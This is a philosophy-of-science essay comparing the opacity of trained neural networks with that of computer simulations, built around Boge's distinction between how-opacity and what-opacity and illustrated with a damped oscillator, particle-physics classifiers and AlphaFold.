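# Whether deep learning is opaque in a new way compared with computer simulation

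## How a simulation and a trained network are made, and what opacity means

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, what follows from a model that its makers have stated. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists brought the method into science just after the Second World War, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), its users now range from astrophysicists to economists. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is trained by an automated procedure that fits the weights to data. Deep learning means training networks that pass their input through several layers of weights in turn.

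Philosophers of science describe both computer simulations and trained networks as opaque because each performs more calculations than anybody can follow. Some add that a network is opaque in another way, because training determines what it models without anyone writing it down, and the people who use it may not know what it learned. Others reply that the makers of simulations also fail to understand much of what their programs contain, or that older methods of fitting models to data were already opaque in this way. Much of this dispute depends on how people build simulations and networks and on what "opaque" means.

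### Building a simulation

Modellers begin with a concept of the target, the part of the world they want to study. They decide which things in it matter and how those things act on one another, and they write this down as equations. Most of these equations describe continuous change, but a digital computer carries out separate operations on numbers of limited length. So the modellers discretise the equations by dividing time (and often space) into small steps and replacing each equation with a recipe for getting from one step to the next. They turn the recipe into an algorithm, write it as code and run it. The program only approximates the original equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the same algorithm can produce different numbers in another programming language or on another machine.

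Take a weight on a spring that gradually loses its swing to friction, which physicists call a damped oscillator. The modeller's concept of it is simple. The spring pulls the weight back towards its resting place, harder the further away the weight is, and friction holds the weight back, harder the faster it moves. The modeller leaves out the mass of the spring, draughts in the room and much else. In mathematical form:

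x'' = −2γx' − ω²x

Here x is the distance from the resting place, x' is the velocity (v for short) and x'' the acceleration. The number γ sets the strength of the friction, and ω sets how fast the weight would swing without any. With a time step of 0.01, the program repeats two lines:

new v = v + 0.01 × (−2γv − ω²x)

new x = x + 0.01 × (new v)

Let γ be 0.1 and ω be 2, and let the weight start at x = 1 with v = 0. The acceleration is then −4, so the first step gives v = −0.04 and x = 0.9996. This equation happens to have an exact solution, so we can compare the simulated values with it.

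| Step | Time | Acceleration | New velocity | New position | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −4.00000 | −0.04000 | 0.99960 | 0.99980 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −3.99040 | −0.07990 | 0.99880 | 0.99920 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −3.97922 | −0.11970 | 0.99760 | 0.99820 |

After a thousand steps, at t = 10, the program puts the weight at about 0.168, while the exact solution puts it at 0.175. Discretisation causes the difference. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the difference to roughly a tenth but takes ten times as much computing.

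Each step takes seven additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the whole run takes 7,000. Anyone with a pocket calculator could check them all in about nineteen hours, at ten seconds each, but nobody does. Programmers check a few steps by hand, compare the output with an exact solution where one exists, and see whether a smaller step size changes the answer.

One line of this program sets the friction, γ, to 0.1. A modeller who changes it to 0.2 knows before running the program that the swing will die away twice as fast, because γ stood for friction before anyone wrote the code. In large simulations, a parameter's meaning can be less clear, because modellers also tune uncertain numbers, adjusting them until the output matches observations.

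### Training a network

The makers of a network instead start with an architecture, a loss function and training data, according to the usual procedure described by Stein and Raidl (2026) in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The architecture is the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the simple function that each unit applies to its input. It defines a huge family of functions, one for every possible setting of the weights. The loss function measures how far a network's answers are from the correct ones. A learning algorithm starts from an initial setting of the weights and changes them gradually so that the loss on the training data falls. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. The researchers then try the network on a test set, which is data they kept out of the training, and if it does badly they adjust their choices and train again.

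For the oscillator, suppose that someone has recorded trajectories of the weight, that is, long lists of its position and velocity at intervals of 0.01. The network is to take the present position and velocity as its two inputs and return their values 0.01 later as its two outputs. Between input and output the researcher places two hidden layers of 32 units each. Write s for the pair (x, v). The network computes

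u = tanh(As + a), w = tanh(Bu + b), next s = Cw + c

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A, B and C are tables of numbers; a, b and c are lists. The first layer holds 2 × 32 + 32 = 96 adjustable numbers, the second 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056 and the output layer 32 × 2 + 2 = 66, which makes 1,218 in all.

The loss L is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the recorded next state, over all pairs of successive states in the recordings. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, calculates for every weight how L would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small amount the other way:

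new weight = weight − η × (∂L/∂weight)

The researcher picks a small number for the learning rate η. After thousands of repetitions, L is low and the 1,218 numbers have stopped changing. The researcher can then start from x = 1, v = 0 and feed each answer back in as the next input, much as the simulation does, without ever having typed in an equation of motion.

Real networks of this kind can be smaller still. Brantner and Tyranowski (2026), in *Learning deterministic and stochastic forced Hamiltonian systems*, trained some on the damped oscillator. For each of six friction strengths, they made a data set by sampling the exact solution from 400 starting points, at intervals of 0.13 up to time 13. On each data set they trained a general-purpose network with 72 parameters and a structured network with 74, whose layout follows the structure of mechanics, with separate sub-networks for kinetic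 energy, potential energy and force. Neither network received the friction coefficient as an input, so it could affect the weights only through the trajectories. On 49 new starting points, the structured network had the lower average error at all six friction strengths. Both networks followed the exact solution closely when friction was strong, but at the weakest friction the general-purpose network followed it much less closely over long times.

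Brantner and Tyranowski also trained networks on an oscillator under a periodic push, with time as an extra input. The recordings stopped at a time of about 9, and the networks made substantial errors after that. The researchers corrected this by repeating the learned pattern periodically, which they could justify because they knew the equation and its period.

### Where the friction went

No one can point to γ in the 1,218-parameter network, whose architecture sets no parameter aside for it. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all the numbers that lead into and out of them, leaves the network's function exactly the same, so no job is tied to a particular position. Training from different random starting weights will also normally produce different final weights. Someone could check the 2,304 multiplications and additions and the 64 uses of tanh behind a single prediction,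 find them all correct, and still not have found the friction.

Friction does, however, leave a trace in what the network computes. For the equation above, one time step h shrinks the area of any small patch of states (x, v) by the factor e^(−2γh), here 0.998. Someone who knows the equation can feed the trained network a few states, estimate this factor from its outputs and solve for γ, though an error of 0.0001 in the factor shifts γ by 5 per cent. Without knowing the equation, a person would have no reason to compute the factor or to connect it with friction.

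Designers can also build a network with a place for a parameter. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) describes a network with a narrow middle layer of three units, trained on simulated recordings of a damped pendulum. The researchers gave it no physical concepts, yet one of the three units came to hold the damping factor and another the spring constant. They showed this by plotting each unit's activity against the true values of the two constants, which they knew because they had simulated the pendulum themselves. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) studies the same oscillator equation in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper proposes several methods that the networks might use, applies four tests for traces of each method in their internal states, and concludes that they use a known numerical technique, the matrix exponential.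 So "no known place" describes what people know about a network before this kind of investigation, which nobody needs in order to find γ in the simulation's code.

Fitting numbers to data does not by itself make their meaning unclear. One worked example in *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, a tutorial by de Miranda, de Lima and Farias (2025), fits the parameters of the pendulum's equation. The data determine the parameters' values, but the person who wrote the equation had already decided what they stand for.

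### Humphreys's definitions

The vocabulary of the debate comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), a book on computational methods in science, he called the relation between the initial and final states of a simulation opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) starts its critical study of opacity from this passage.

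Most later writers use the definition that Humphreys (2008) gave a few years afterwards in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which appeared online in 2008 and in the journal's 2009 volume. He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys answered that computational science pushes human beings out of the centre of the making of knowledge, and he named opacity as one of four new issues that follow. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". In a stronger sense, a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X, because of the kind of creature it is, could not know all those elements.

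With simulations, the process Humphreys has in mind is the computation that leads from the abstract model to the output. Whether the model fits the world is a separate question. A network involves two computations, the training run and the calculation of each prediction. It is not obvious that what the weights have come to model is an element of either, so some philosophers treat ignorance of it as a second dimension of opacity.

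Because the definition refers to an agent, the same program can be opaque to its user but not to its author. People often call simulations opaque without saying to whom, and Beisbart suggests reading this as opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average abilities. Opacity can also end. The oscillator run is no longer opaque to the checker after the nineteen hours with the calculator, if the checker can keep all of it in mind. Humphreys argued, against Frigg and Reiss, that if mathematicians found an exact solution for a model that now needs a computer, the opacity between the model and its application would also disappear. The oscillator has such a solution, and a physicist who uses it can ignore the thousand steps.

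The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is the most problematic part of the definition. Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process, and he gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart objects that it is unclear what an agent must know about an element (that it exists, what it does in the computation, or that its result is correct) and how finely to divide the process. The oscillator run can be described as one computation that approximately solves an equation, as 1,000 updates, as 7,000 arithmetical operations, or as a still larger number of events in a processor. If the elements are large, a scientist can easily know them, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so the definition again fails to make the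 simulation opaque.

Durán and Formanek (2018) had already offered a repair in *Grounds for trust*. They take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, an argument that runs from the model and its starting values to the output. A process is then opaque to an agent who lacks access to all the steps and cannot survey them, that is, check the whole justification in a finite time. Their example of a transparent process is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by somebody who knows the computer's circuits and can justify every step. Beisbart grants that the repair avoids his dilemma, because nobody can check the whole of a large simulation by hand, however it is divided up, but he finds it too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

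Whether the lack of an identifiable place for γ in the oscillator network counts as opacity depends on which reading we choose. It does not count if opacity means that nobody can check the justification, because a checker can verify the network's arithmetic without knowing what any weight stands for. It probably does count if opacity also includes not understanding why an outcome arises, because someone who cannot say how the network takes account of friction does not fully understand why it predicts that the swing will shrink.

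Essential opacity also depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek point out that there is no logical contradiction in a person surveying every step of a climate simulation, so if "impossible" meant logically impossible, nothing would be essentially opaque. Metaphysical impossibility would require a theory of human nature, and physical impossibility would depend on which physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading on which people have finite time, space and mental capacity. This agrees with Humphreys, who insists that philosophers of science should ask what people can do in practice. By that standard the oscillator run is not essentially opaque, because a person could check its 7,000 operations in a weekend. But if a computer performs a billion operations a second for one hour, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than a million years to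 check them, so that run would be essentially opaque.

Julian Newman, whose objection Durán and Formanek discuss, regards such opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering and argues that a well-built modular program is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself hides information, since programmers deliberately hide the details of lower levels from those who work at higher ones. Their reply is convincing for large programs, but Newman is still partly right, because modular code makes errors easier to find and correct even when nobody can check everything.

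Humphreys devised his definitions for programs like the oscillator simulation, in which a person wrote down what every parameter means before the first run. When nobody knows what the weights of a trained network stand for, this may be a new kind of opacity that computer simulations do not have. Or simulations and older fitted models may also have parameters whose meaning nobody knows, in which case deep learning differs only in degree.

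## The argument that training adds a second kind of opacity

In 2022 Florian Boge, a philosopher of science at TU Dortmund University, argued that trained networks have an opacity of their own. Using Humphreys's definition of opacity, he identifies two things people may not know about a network. The first is how it changes its weights during training and how, once trained, it computes an answer. Boge calls this h-opacity, for "how". The second is what it learned, meaning what about the data drives its success. He calls this w-opacity, for "what".

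Boge does not number his premises, but there are six:

1. The makers of a simulation form a concept of its target before the first run and write that concept into the program.
2. What stays opaque in a simulation is the computation, which is too long for anyone to follow.
3. An automated procedure fits a network's weights to data, and nobody gives the weights a meaning.
4. A network's success depends on features of the data (properties on which its output depends) that nobody entered and that its users may not know. These features matter, because they offer scientists the best chance of understanding the phenomenon.
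5. Researchers can reduce their ignorance of these features without reducing how-opacity, and the other way round.
6. Simulations have no counterpart to this ignorance.

Deep learning is therefore opaque in a way that simulation is not. Boge also warns that networks may lead scientists to discoveries they cannot explain.

### Weights that nobody gave a meaning

Boge uses the equation of the damped oscillator to explain the difference between the two kinds of model. He points out that x can be the position of a weight on a spring, the concentration of a chemical or a smoothed count of the animals in a population, and that t need not even be time. The meaning of γ changes with the meaning of x. If x is the position of the weight, γ stands for friction, but if x is the concentration of the chemical, γ stands for something else. On each reading, the symbols stand for something in the target.

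His example of a network is a tiny one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It can learn the "exclusive or", which means that it gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. One setting of the weights that does this is

y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2 × max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

For the inputs 0 and 0 the result is 0, for 1 and 0 it is 1, and for 1 and 1 it is 2 − 2 = 0. The inputs may stand for the truth of two statements, the state of two diodes or the occurrence of two events. Changing the reading changes what y means. Boge argues that the weights have no meaning under any of these readings. The meaning of the whole network comes from how people think of its input and output.

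He calls such models *c-instrumental*. They help people predict, but they are devoid of content because most of their parts need not stand for anything. A model with unrealistic assumptions, by contrast, can still explain something. Boge's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971), in which black and white dots on a chessboard move according to the colour of their neighbours. Even a modest preference for neighbours of one's own colour produces segregated areas. The model is crude, but a dot stands for a household and a move for a change of address, so people can learn from it how segregation might come about without institutional racism.

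Premise 3 allows that people can often give weights or units a meaning afterwards. The "exclusive or" network is small enough for a reader to work out that its first term counts the inputs that are on and its second corrects the result when both are on. Boge mentions units in image-recognition networks that respond to edges or to hues. He maintains only that such meanings are not there from the start and that the network predicts just as well without them. He also attributes c-instrumentality to the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of spectral lines without explaining them, and to statistical models that people fit to data without a theory of how the data arose. Premise 3 alone therefore cannot establish that deep learning is new.

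Boge does not regard how-opacity as new either. Like the opacity of simulations, it comes from the complexity of the algorithm, and he thinks it does little harm to understanding. Here he follows the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who observes that a person can learn from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language it uses or whether it runs on a computer. So the case for a new kind of opacity depends on the features that training picks up.

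### Evidence from particle physics and protein structure

Boge takes his main evidence from particle physics. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) asked whether deep networks could do without the variables that physicists construct by hand. The networks had to distinguish two types of simulated proton collisions. In the "signal" collisions, hypothetical new Higgs bosons appeared and decayed at once. In the "background" collisions, a pair of top quarks decayed into the same visible particles.

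Each collision came with 21 low-level features, which are close to what a detector measures, such as the momentum of each particle. It also came with seven high-level features, which physicists calculate from the low-level ones. These are invariant masses. If a particle decays into B and C, physicists can recover its mass from the energies E and momenta **p** of the two products:

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |**p**_B + **p**_C|²

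In signal collisions some of these masses cluster around the masses of the new bosons, which no detector could record directly.

Baldi and colleagues trained shallow networks, with one hidden layer, and deep networks, with five layers of 300 units, on the low-level features alone, the high-level features alone, and both together. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 500,000 further collisions. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen signal collision above a randomly chosen background collision, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They repeated the experiment on a second task, with hypothetical supersymmetric particles as the signal.

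| Task | Network | Low-level features | High-level features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons | shallow | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Higgs bosons | deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Supersymmetric particles | shallow | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| Supersymmetric particles | deep | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.876 |

On the Higgs task, the shallow network did better with the masses physicists had calculated than with the raw measurements. The deep network did much better with the raw measurements than with the masses, and adding the masses to the raw measurements improved its score by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks are "automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features".

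The scores alone do not establish this. *Deep Extreme Feature Extraction* (2016) suggests instead that the deep network scored about the same with and without the masses because it did not make full use of either the high-level or the low-level features. Some of the original numbers fit this explanation, since a six-layer network reached 0.888 on the low-level features, so the five-layer network had not extracted everything. But these numbers do not show whether it missed the information in the masses.

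Baldi and colleagues also trained networks to calculate the seven masses from the 21 measurements. A shallow network did this almost as well as a six-layer one, with a mean squared error of 0.089 compared with 0.081, although shallow networks were much worse than deep ones at classifying collisions. The experiment shows that such networks can approximate the masses, but not that the deep classifier does so when classifying collisions.

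A different comparison supports premise 4 better. The deep network scored 0.800 on the masses alone and 0.880 on the raw measurements, so the measurements must contain information about the two types of collision that the seven masses leave out. In a search with 100 signal and about 1,000 background collisions, using the measurements instead of the masses would raise the expected significance of a discovery from 3.6 to 4.9 standard deviations. To find out where the gain came from, Baldi and colleagues set both networks to reject 90 per cent of the background and looked at the collisions that remained. The shallow network, working from the masses, kept collisions whose masses lay near the values typical of the signal. The deep network kept these and also found signal collisions among masses where background dominates. The researchers did not name the feature responsible, so this is an example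 of something that a network picked up and its makers could not identify.

On the supersymmetry task, the shallow network already scored 0.867 on the raw measurements, and a deep network scored only 0.005 higher. Baldi and colleagues inferred that physicists may gain little on this task by constructing further high-level features. How much a network learns beyond what people already know therefore depends on the problem.

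Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, tried to find out directly which physical quantities a network uses. They simulated a million proton collisions that produce an electron and a positron. In the background the pair comes from a photon, and in the signal it comes from a hypothetical heavy particle called Z′. The networks received only the energies and momenta of the electron and the positron. If Z′ couples equally to left-handed and right-handed particles (two states that differ in how a particle's spin relates to its motion), theory implies that signal and background differ only in the pair's invariant mass.

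Their method, data planing, removes one quantity, such as mass, from the data. To remove mass, the researchers sort the collisions by mass and weight each one in inverse proportion to the number of collisions at that mass. Every mass then counts equally in both the signal and the background, so a network can't use mass to tell them apart. The researchers then train new networks on the weighted data and measure how far the score falls.

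A network with three hidden layers scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494 after planing, about the same as guessing. A network without hidden layers, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, fell from 0.746 to 0.506. Chang and colleagues then let Z′ couple only to left-handed particles. This time, the network without hidden layers still scored 0.627 after they planed away the mass, so some information remained. They noticed that the electron was usually faster along the beam than the positron, and defined a variable for the difference. When they planed away both the mass and this variable, the simple network's score fell to 0.524 and the deep network's to 0.532.

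Chang and colleagues trained a new network after each planing, so strictly speaking the experiment measures what the data contain. They assume that a sufficiently deep network with enough training comes close to the lowest possible error. Given this assumption, we can also draw a conclusion about the original network. If only the mass distinguishes signal from background, a network that scores 0.989 must give answers that depend on the mass, although it need not contain a unit or a layer whose value is the mass. Chang and colleagues make a similar point with the simpler example of a network that learns to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network finds a circular border but has no means of identifying it as a circle.

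Boge's third case concerns proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into a shape. Andrew Senior and colleagues, who built the first version of the AlphaFold program at DeepMind, reported in 2020 that a network could predict the distances between the amino acids of a folded protein from data about the chain. To find which inputs each prediction depended on, they used integrated gradients, a technique that moves step by step from a neutral input to the actual one and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each part of the input along the way. For pairs of amino acids in direct contact, the most influential inputs all belonged to the local structures, such as helices, that contained one or both members of the pair, or to the connections between such structures. Biologists call these local structures secondary structure. Boge infers that the network uses information about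 secondary structure that is hidden in the data.

Unlike planing, an attribution map of this kind describes one trained network, but it ranks inputs and does not identify a feature. Biologists recognised secondary structure in the map because they already had the concept and knew the structures from experiments. Boge concedes that the researchers in all these studies already had the relevant knowledge. His premise is an extrapolation for a network trained on a phenomenon that nobody understands, though the unexplained part of the Higgs score makes the extrapolation plausible.

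Whether the unknown features matter also depends on what the model is for. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti argues that in cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain a cancer need to match the parts of a model to genes and processes, while biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can check the result against clinical and laboratory measures. Boge is concerned with understanding throughout, and his claim that the features matter holds when the aim is to explain.

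### Whether the two kinds of ignorance are separate

An opponent could accept all this evidence and reply that what-opacity is only how-opacity under another description. Boge answers with premise 5. He pictures the total opacity of a network as a function of two variables and asks whether researchers can change one while the other stays fixed. By his criterion, two features of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address them with two sets of variables that have no member in common and refer to different features of the process. One set describes the network and its training, such as its weights and activation functions. The other describes the task, such as masses or protein structures. Boge accepts that many studies address both kinds of opacity at once, but his argument needs only one such pair of sets.

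For how-opacity he chooses Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They followed small networks through training, with up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. There were 12 binary inputs and so 4,096 possible input patterns, each labelled 0 or 1 by a rule that included some chance. For every layer T, they calculated its mutual information with the input X and with the label Y. Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable tells us about another:

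I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

A layer that keeps all 4,096 patterns apart has 12 bits of information about the input and about 0.99 bits about the label, the maximum for each. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random weights and plotted each layer as a point with these two quantities as coordinates. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. During the rest of training, which was much longer, they lost information about the input. The researchers called this loss "compression" and believed it largely explains why deep networks do well on new data.

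Boge contrasts this study with the one by Chang and colleagues. In his view, what the 4,096 patterns stood for made no difference to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's finding about how networks learn, and the course of the training made no difference to Chang and colleagues' finding about what their networks depended on. He concludes that the criterion holds.

The study he chose for how-opacity is shaky. Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated its experiment with a different activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which flattens out at both ends, whereas Saxe and colleagues used ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), compression then disappeared everywhere except in the last layer, which still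 used a function that flattens out, and the same happened on a task with handwritten digits. Compression would thus be an effect of the activation function, not of the learning process. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that Saxe and colleagues were accused in a reply of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly.

Later work mostly favoured the doubters. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image-processing networks, even with tanh. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review in which Geiger judged it more likely that compression is absent. Ravid Schwartz-Ziv (by then spelled Shwartz-Ziv) also listed the original paper as not yet published in a peer-reviewed venue in his dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

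Boge knows of the objection by Saxe and colleagues but considers it unimportant for his purpose, since he needs only a study that helps people understand how certain networks learn. He is right that the objection does not refute the criterion. Saxe and colleagues provide a better example than the one he chose, because they showed that the network's activation function determines whether compression happens, without needing to know what the data meant.

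The two sets of variables are less separate than Boge suggests, though. A layer's information about the label is defined in terms of the label, which belongs to the task. Boge replies that the task stayed fixed while the layers changed, but Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also tried a second rule for the labels and varied the share of patterns used for training from 3 to 85 per cent. Chang and colleagues varied the network, comparing versions with and without hidden layers to learn whether the remaining information was a linear function of the inputs.

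Still, the two studies differ. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that re-encoding a layer reversibly does not change mutual information, even if the individual units then encode entirely different features. No result expressed in this measure could therefore show that a network relies on the mass of a particle.

A more serious weakness of the criterion is that separate methods can address the same ignorance. Someone who wants to know the strength of the friction in a network trained on the damped oscillator can estimate it from the network's outputs or, if the network has a narrow middle layer like the one in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, read it off the unit that holds the damping factor. The two methods use disjoint sets of variables but answer the same question. Boge's criterion also requires the variables to refer to different features of the process, which excludes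 some such cases. But his opponent disputes that the "how" and the "what" of a network are different features, so the requirement assumes part of the conclusion.

A more direct argument for premise 5 is that people can have either sort of knowledge without the other. Chang and colleagues know that a good classifier of their first Z′ must rely on the mass, but they do not know how any network calculates its answer. A person who has checked every multiplication in the oscillator network, and every step of its training, may not know that friction is involved. This second case is less secure, because an opponent can say that checking the arithmetic is not enough to know how the network works. On this view, knowing how it works means knowing which quantities it calculates on the way to its answer, which is close to knowing what it learned.

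One could also separate kinds of opacity by their causes. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five common properties of deep networks and argues that each of two kinds of opacity stems from only one of them. Different causes would be better evidence for different kinds than different methods are, since two methods can lead to the same fact. Boge suggests that how-opacity comes from the complexity of the algorithm and what-opacity from the automated fit, but he doesn't use these causes in his criterion.

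### Three meanings of "what was learned"

The phrase "what the network learned" can have three meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. It can mean which input features the output depends on. Planing and attribution maps address this question. It can mean which internal representation or algorithm the network uses, for example whether some unit holds the damping factor, or whether the network calculates a matrix exponential, as *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* concludes for the oscillator. Or it can mean which regularity in the world the network has captured, for example a law of motion or only a pattern that holds during the recordings.

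Someone may know the answer to one of these questions and not to the others. Brantner and Tyranowski's networks for the periodically pushed oscillator became inaccurate beyond the end of the recordings, although it was clear which inputs they received. Brantner and Tyranowski could see that the networks had learned a regularity narrower than the law without knowing the internal algorithm. Ratti mentions networks that might label medical images as cancerous because of non-medical information accidentally left in the images. A researcher who discovered this would know the relevant input feature and that the network had captured nothing about cancer.

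Boge's official definition of what-opacity concerns unknown input features, which he describes as complex features that a network can abstract from the data and use to discriminate. He distinguishes what-opacity from ignorance of the mechanisms in the world, since any new data are puzzling until somebody explains them, whether or not a network is involved. In his account, scientists who want to understand a phenomenon through a network must decide what the input and output stand for, find out what the trained network represents, and connect this to mechanisms using background knowledge. What-opacity obstructs the second step. Sullivan's link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, belongs to the third. But Boge also says that what-opacity bears more on understanding the world than on understanding the machine, which makes it easy to shift from discussing input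 features to discussing regularities.

In work from 2020 and 2021 that Ratti sets out, Humphreys writes about *representational opacity* in deep networks, focusing mainly on their internal representations. People design the hardware and the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the representations. Ratti illustrates this with psychiatry, where specialists used to choose features of brain images themselves, such as the thickness of the cortex, and where a network can now construct its own. According to Humphreys, such representations are implicit, meaning that a person has to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed. In a traditional scientific model, most elements stand for one thing each, whereas in a deep network many units share in representing a feature and each unit shares in representing many. Humphreys suspects that some of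 these representations refer to aspects of reality that human beings cannot interpret, which would make the regularity in the world opaque as well.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede separates a functional from a relational sense of "representation". In the functional sense, patterns of activity in a network are representations because of the part they play in it, as one might say of patterns of activity in a brain. In the relational sense, something is a representation only if it stands for something else. Finding a unit that responds to edges, or to damping, therefore shows at most that a network has a representation in the functional sense, and leaves open whether the unit also stands for something in the world.

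Paul Grünke, who has written with Boge on opacity in particle physics, has defined *model-opacity*, which concerns the regularity in the world and arises because the evidence leaves open how a network relates to the physical phenomenon behind the data. He distinguishes it from the opacity that comes from complexity, which all experiments in modern particle physics share, and from the opacity specific to machine learning as a method. Model-opacity is thus closer to Sullivan's link uncertainty than to Boge's what-opacity, although Grünke and Boge both arrive at their notions by asking what a machine learns rather than how it learns.

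The strength of Boge's argument depends on which of the three meanings "what was learned" has. If it means the input features that matter, premise 5 is fairly secure, because Chang and colleagues could study these features while hardly looking inside the network. But then it is less clear that simulations differ, since modellers may also not know which features of the starting values determine a run's outcome. If it means the internal representation, the contrast with simulations is sharper, because programmers named the variables in the simulation code. But then premise 5 is weaker, since someone who knows the internal representations and the algorithm knows a great deal about how the network computes.

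### Whether a network contains a model

Boge's view of what models are rules out the internal reading for him. A referee suggested to him that a network may develop an internal model of the patterns in its data, from which scientists could learn directly. Boge answers that models are tools conscious agents use to gain knowledge, and that networks are not such agents. Unless scientists construct it, the internal model "is literally nowhere". In his view, talk of such a model is a metaphor for the fact that a scientist who interprets a network in the right way may get ideas for new models.

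On the input reading, Boge's denial that there is a model inside the network is compatible with his claim of what-opacity. Whether a classifier's output depends on the mass is a fact about the function it computes and its input data. That fact would hold, and people could be ignorant of it, even if nothing inside the network represented anything.

They are harder to combine when he speaks of "automatically discovered insights". If a network is not the sort of thing that can have a model, it is hard to see how it can have an insight or make a discovery. To be consistent, he has to translate these phrases. "The network discovered the mass" would have to mean that training produced a function whose output varies with the mass. This smaller claim is all that the experiments of Baldi and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues support.

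Boge could also relax his view of models and agree with defenders of internal representations that a unit that reliably tracks the damping factor represents it, whether or not anybody uses the unit. This would give him something richer for people to be ignorant of, but he would have to explain what makes the unit a representation in Duede's relational sense.

### The restatement of 2025

Three years later, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, written for a 2025 yearbook of the philosophy of technology, Boge condensed what-opacity into the question "What does AI actually learn?" He repeated that this dimension of opacity is new and seems to be unique to AI systems. His evidence was again the study by Chang and colleagues. He wrote that a network fails once physicists erase the relevant quantities from the data, and that it must therefore have discovered these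 quantities itself. He did not mention that the networks that failed were new ones, trained on data from which the information was missing. Concluding that the original network had discovered the quantities requires assuming that it was close to the best possible classifier.

Boge makes two concessions in the same piece, both of which go back to a 2019 article written with Grünke. They added a third level, fundamental opacity, to Humphreys's opacity and essential opacity. A process is fundamentally opaque if nobody at all can know all its relevant elements. Boge's first concession is that AI adds no deeper level of opacity, because all three levels occur without it.

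The second concerns the source of the opacity. AI is opaque in its particular way because people delegate the learning of new facts to a machine, so the opacity is inherent in the method and not just a result of complexity. Boge notes that even in networks small enough to inspect, it is not clear at first what the individual units do. But he grants that inherently opaque methods are not new, since measuring instruments have this opacity too. Their manufacturers know only up to a point how a device works in detail and otherwise rely on tests, rules of thumb and experience, and the uncertainty grows when parts from several manufacturers interact. He concludes that the opacity of machine learning is to some extent continuous with that of instruments.

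These concessions narrow the 2022 argument but do not contradict it, because it compared networks with simulations and other scientific models and did not discuss measuring instruments. The subject of the ignorance is still new, namely the information that a network takes from the data, so the argument now depends mostly on the claim that simulations have no counterpart to this information.

Boge defends that claim briefly. One objection is that people may be equally ignorant of which features of a simulation's starting values drive its success. He replies that the simulation's algorithm contains all the information about what makes those values lead to a particular output. But a trained network's weights also contain all the information about what makes an input lead to an output. The difference can only be that people wrote the simulation's algorithm and know what they put into it.

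The Higgs study shows that this knowledge may be limited. Baldi and colleagues produced all their collisions with simulation programs based on processes that physicists had written down. In principle, those programs determine the best possible classifier, which is the probability of a set of measurements in a signal collision divided by its probability in a background collision. Nobody can calculate this ratio directly, because there are too many possible combinations of measurements. So when the deep network did better than the physicists' seven masses, it was relying on a feature of their own simulations' output that they had not recognised.

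## Whether modellers know what their simulations contain

Boge's case for a new kind of opacity depends on the claim that the long computation is the only part of a simulation its makers can't follow. This is true of the damped oscillator, but simulations of the climate or of a black hole contain formulas for processes too small to calculate, and researchers adjust the numbers in those formulas until the output looks right. The modellers may not know what some of these numbers have come to represent, or which parts of the program make it succeed or fail.

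### Formulas that stand in for clouds

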